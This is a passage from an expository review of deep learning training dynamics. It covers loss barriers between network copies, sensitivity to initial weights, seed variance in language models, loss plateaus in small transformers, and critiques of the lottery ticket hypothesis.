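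Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two copies' final weights. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two ends. They called the network stable if the barrier, averaged over three initialisations with three pairs of runs each, was below 2 percentage points.

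| Network and data | First split point at which the copies stay connected |
|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | the start of training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Splitting any of the larger networks at the very start raised the error in the middle of the line to the level of random guessing. Later splits leave less time for the copies to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also trained copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full length after the split, and the barriers were the same. The percentages for the two ImageNet networks refer to errors on new images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split point tested.

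Two solutions can compute the same function even when there is a loss barrier between them. With the two-neuron student and perpendicular teachers, one run can end with its neurons at $(v_1,v_2)$ and another at $(v_2,v_1)$, so both have zero loss and compute the same function. Halfway between them, both neurons equal $\frac12(v_1+v_2)$ and the loss is 0.091, slightly above that of the symmetric saddle.

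A barrier on the straight line between two networks also does not show that they lie in separate basins, if a basin is defined as surrounding a connected set of minima. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found curved paths of constant loss between image classifiers trained from different initialisations, and they expected such paths between all of their own networks.

### One changed weight

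Minibatch noise acts at every step, so the split experiments cannot show how sensitive training is to the starting weights alone. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) controlled for this noise by training two copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the same examples in the same order. They changed the weights of one copy once.

A change at the start of training one ten-thousandth the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier by the end. Changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only a change of 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier. The trained networks had similar training and test performance.

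The two copies might have learned the same function with their neurons in a different order, as in the two-neuron example. To test this, Kwok and colleagues used a matching method by Ainsworth and colleagues that reorders one network's neurons, layer by layer, to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Earlier studies had found that such reordering can lower the barriers between networks with independent random starts, but it did not lower them at all between the copies that began almost identical. The copies' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barrier was higher. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies compute different functions, although a better matching method might still find an ordering without a barrier.

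This looks like the branching at a saddle in a small model, but two paths that separate at a strict saddle move apart exponentially, and neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Longer warm-up (a slower rise of the learning rate at the start), larger minibatches and a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive. Combining warm-up with the wider network did not remove the barriers for changes made at initialisation.

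Language models differ from image classifiers here. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on new tasks from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the tasks, the 2-million-step checkpoint gave the largest barriers, so longer training does not always make the outcome more predictable.

### The same training accuracy with different test accuracy

The initialisation scale can change what a large network learns without changing how well it fits its training data. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of 25 different scales, with ten random seeds for each. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a small learning rate and 128 images per step, the networks reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale. Test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale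 to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

Conserved quantities may explain this. In the two-weight model, gradient flow keeps $x^2-y^2$ constant, so its value always depends on where the run started. A penalty on large weights with strength $\lambda$ multiplies this quantity by $e^{-2T}$, where $T$ is $\lambda$ times the sum of all learning rates used. Das and colleagues propose $T$ as the natural measure of time for one way in which training loses its dependence on the start. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a learning rate that fell gradually from 0.01 to zero, $T$ is between 5 and 6 over 300 epochs, which shrinks the quantity more than 20,000-fold. In their experiment, the gap in test accuracy fell to 0.3 points at these settings.

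Adam, at the same small learning rate and without a weight penalty, reduced the gap to 4.3 points. A standard recipe with a large learning rate, momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap and reached 94.2%. So strong dependence on the initial weights occurs mostly in training that resembles gradient flow, the setting of nearly all the exact results on small models. Much deeper networks failed in a different way. With large initial weights, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 often could not fit even the training images.

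### Seeds in language models

Language models trained with different random seeds end with almost the same loss. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports repeated runs of a 124-million-parameter model that changed only the seed for the initial weights or for the data order. The loss curves differed on average by roughly 0.011 to 0.016, which changes the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by less than 2%. For models with 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of language tasks for three seeds, though the spread on a grammar test was 1.6 points.

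Models with similar average loss can differ greatly in single skills. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia language models, which have checkpoints saved throughout training, using ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to continue a repeated list of numbers. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned the task, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

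The skill appeared suddenly, and the probability of the correct answer also jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because that probability can change smoothly, the jump probably wasn't just a result of all-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers blame for such jumps. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide which earlier tokens to use. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, which had failed. This recovered most of the improvement. The tests used simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models acquire harder skills in the same random way.

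### Loss plateaus in small transformers

Transformers trained on a single algorithmic task have plateaus in the loss itself. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. The network learned the first output early, since it is a copy of the first number, but made almost no progress on the other outputs for a while before the loss suddenly fell.

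During the plateau the network tended to repeat the same output, and its internal representations of different positions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Attention was already moving towards the relevant inputs before the loss fell, much as small ReLU neurons turn before they grow. To check that attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu gave a new network the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one and retrained the rest. The plateau disappeared, whereas starting from the trained values of the other layers did not help. They also found repetition and nearly parallel representations early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

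Longer inputs lengthen the plateau. In one task from Baherwani and colleagues, the input is a row of $S$ random bits, and each output bit indicates whether the sum of $s$ particular input bits is odd. With $S=16$ and $s=3$, the loss of a one-layer transformer fell in steps, one for each output bit it learned. The order in which it learned the bits varied with the random seed. With $S=32$, training almost never succeeded within 10,000 steps unless $s$ was 1 or 32. Adding a bias towards the correct attention pattern made learning quick and smooth.

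XOR is the case with two bits. For any $s$ above 1, the same cancellation means there is no first-order signal about which bits matter when the network's weights are small. The number of possible sets of bits also grows quickly, from 560 for 3 bits out of 16 to 12,870 for 8 out of 16 and about 600 million for 16 out of 32. This agrees with the finding that intermediate values of $s$ are the hardest.

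These experiments did not test whether the network was near a saddle during the plateau. Theory provides that link only for simplified models. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies a model whose weights start at a small size $\varepsilon$, near a saddle where all weights are zero. Two of the weight matrices align with a single direction in a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the weights that control attention stay small because they receive no first-order signal. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes saddle-to-saddle learning with several softmax heads when attention depends only on position.

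Zhang and colleagues showed that the critical points of narrower networks also carry over to softmax heads, but they analysed training only for linear attention. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) states that the link between specialising attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers. It also notes that many heads can improve gradually yet together produce a sharp change. A sudden drop in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the weights have just left a saddle.

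### Lottery tickets and races

Baherwani and colleagues found that more attention heads led to a lower final loss on both of their synthetic tasks, and they suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently. This is a version of a popular explanation for the success of large networks. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) to explain why pruning can often remove most of a trained network's weights without reducing accuracy, while a network with this smaller structure is hard to train from the start.

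Frankle and Carbin's method trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the remaining ones to their initial values, and repeats. On small tasks the surviving network, the "winning ticket", trains to full accuracy by itself. They hypothesise that large random networks contain such tickets. They also conjectured, but said they had not tested, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets.

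The lottery ticket hypothesis needed a correction for larger tasks. Frankle and colleagues found that pruned networks reached full accuracy only if they were stable to minibatch noise. When they pruned ResNet-20 to 16.8% of its weights and reset those weights to their random initial values, it was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. When they instead reset the weights to their values from early in training, the pruned network became stable and matched the full network's accuracy.

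*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) explains how training determines which weights survive pruning. It analyses classifiers with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, starting from small weights. A neuron that points far from its target direction mostly turns, and its weights start to grow quickly only once it is close. Neurons that begin near their targets therefore start their exponential growth earlier. As they fit the data, they reduce the error that drives the other neurons, so late neurons stay small and can be pruned. In an experiment with two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, a neuron's initial angle to its target largely predicted the final size of its weights. The same thing happens with the linear teacher.

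The lottery analogy fails because whether a winning ticket succeeds also depends on the rest of the network. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, tested the analogy on a task that needs four hidden neurons. They collected winning tickets, meaning initial weights from which four-neuron student networks had succeeded, and added one random neuron to each. If a winning ticket were enough, all of these larger networks would have succeeded, but only about 65% did. In a larger image classifier, they added back some pruned connections with weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first training step, and accuracy fell.

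The analogy also predicts how fast failures should disappear as networks get wider. A student with one spare neuron contains $n+1$ smaller networks of the teacher's width $n$. If each were an independent ticket, the student would fail only when all of them fail. The failure rates that Safran and Shamir measured allow a check:

| Teacher neurons | Failures at equal width | Lottery prediction with one extra neuron | Failures measured with one extra neuron |
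|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | below 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 14% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 26% | 49.1% |

In every row, the prediction underestimates how often training fails. The smaller networks are far from independent, since any two share all but one of their neurons. Martinelli and colleagues found a much larger mismatch when they varied the width of their student networks, with failures declining far more slowly than expected from the number of possible tickets.

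They propose "escape dimensions" instead, where extra neurons add directions in which a run can leave what would otherwise be a minimum. Safran and colleagues proved this effect for reversed neurons. The lottery picture is exact only when neurons do not affect each other, as on the two-point data set.
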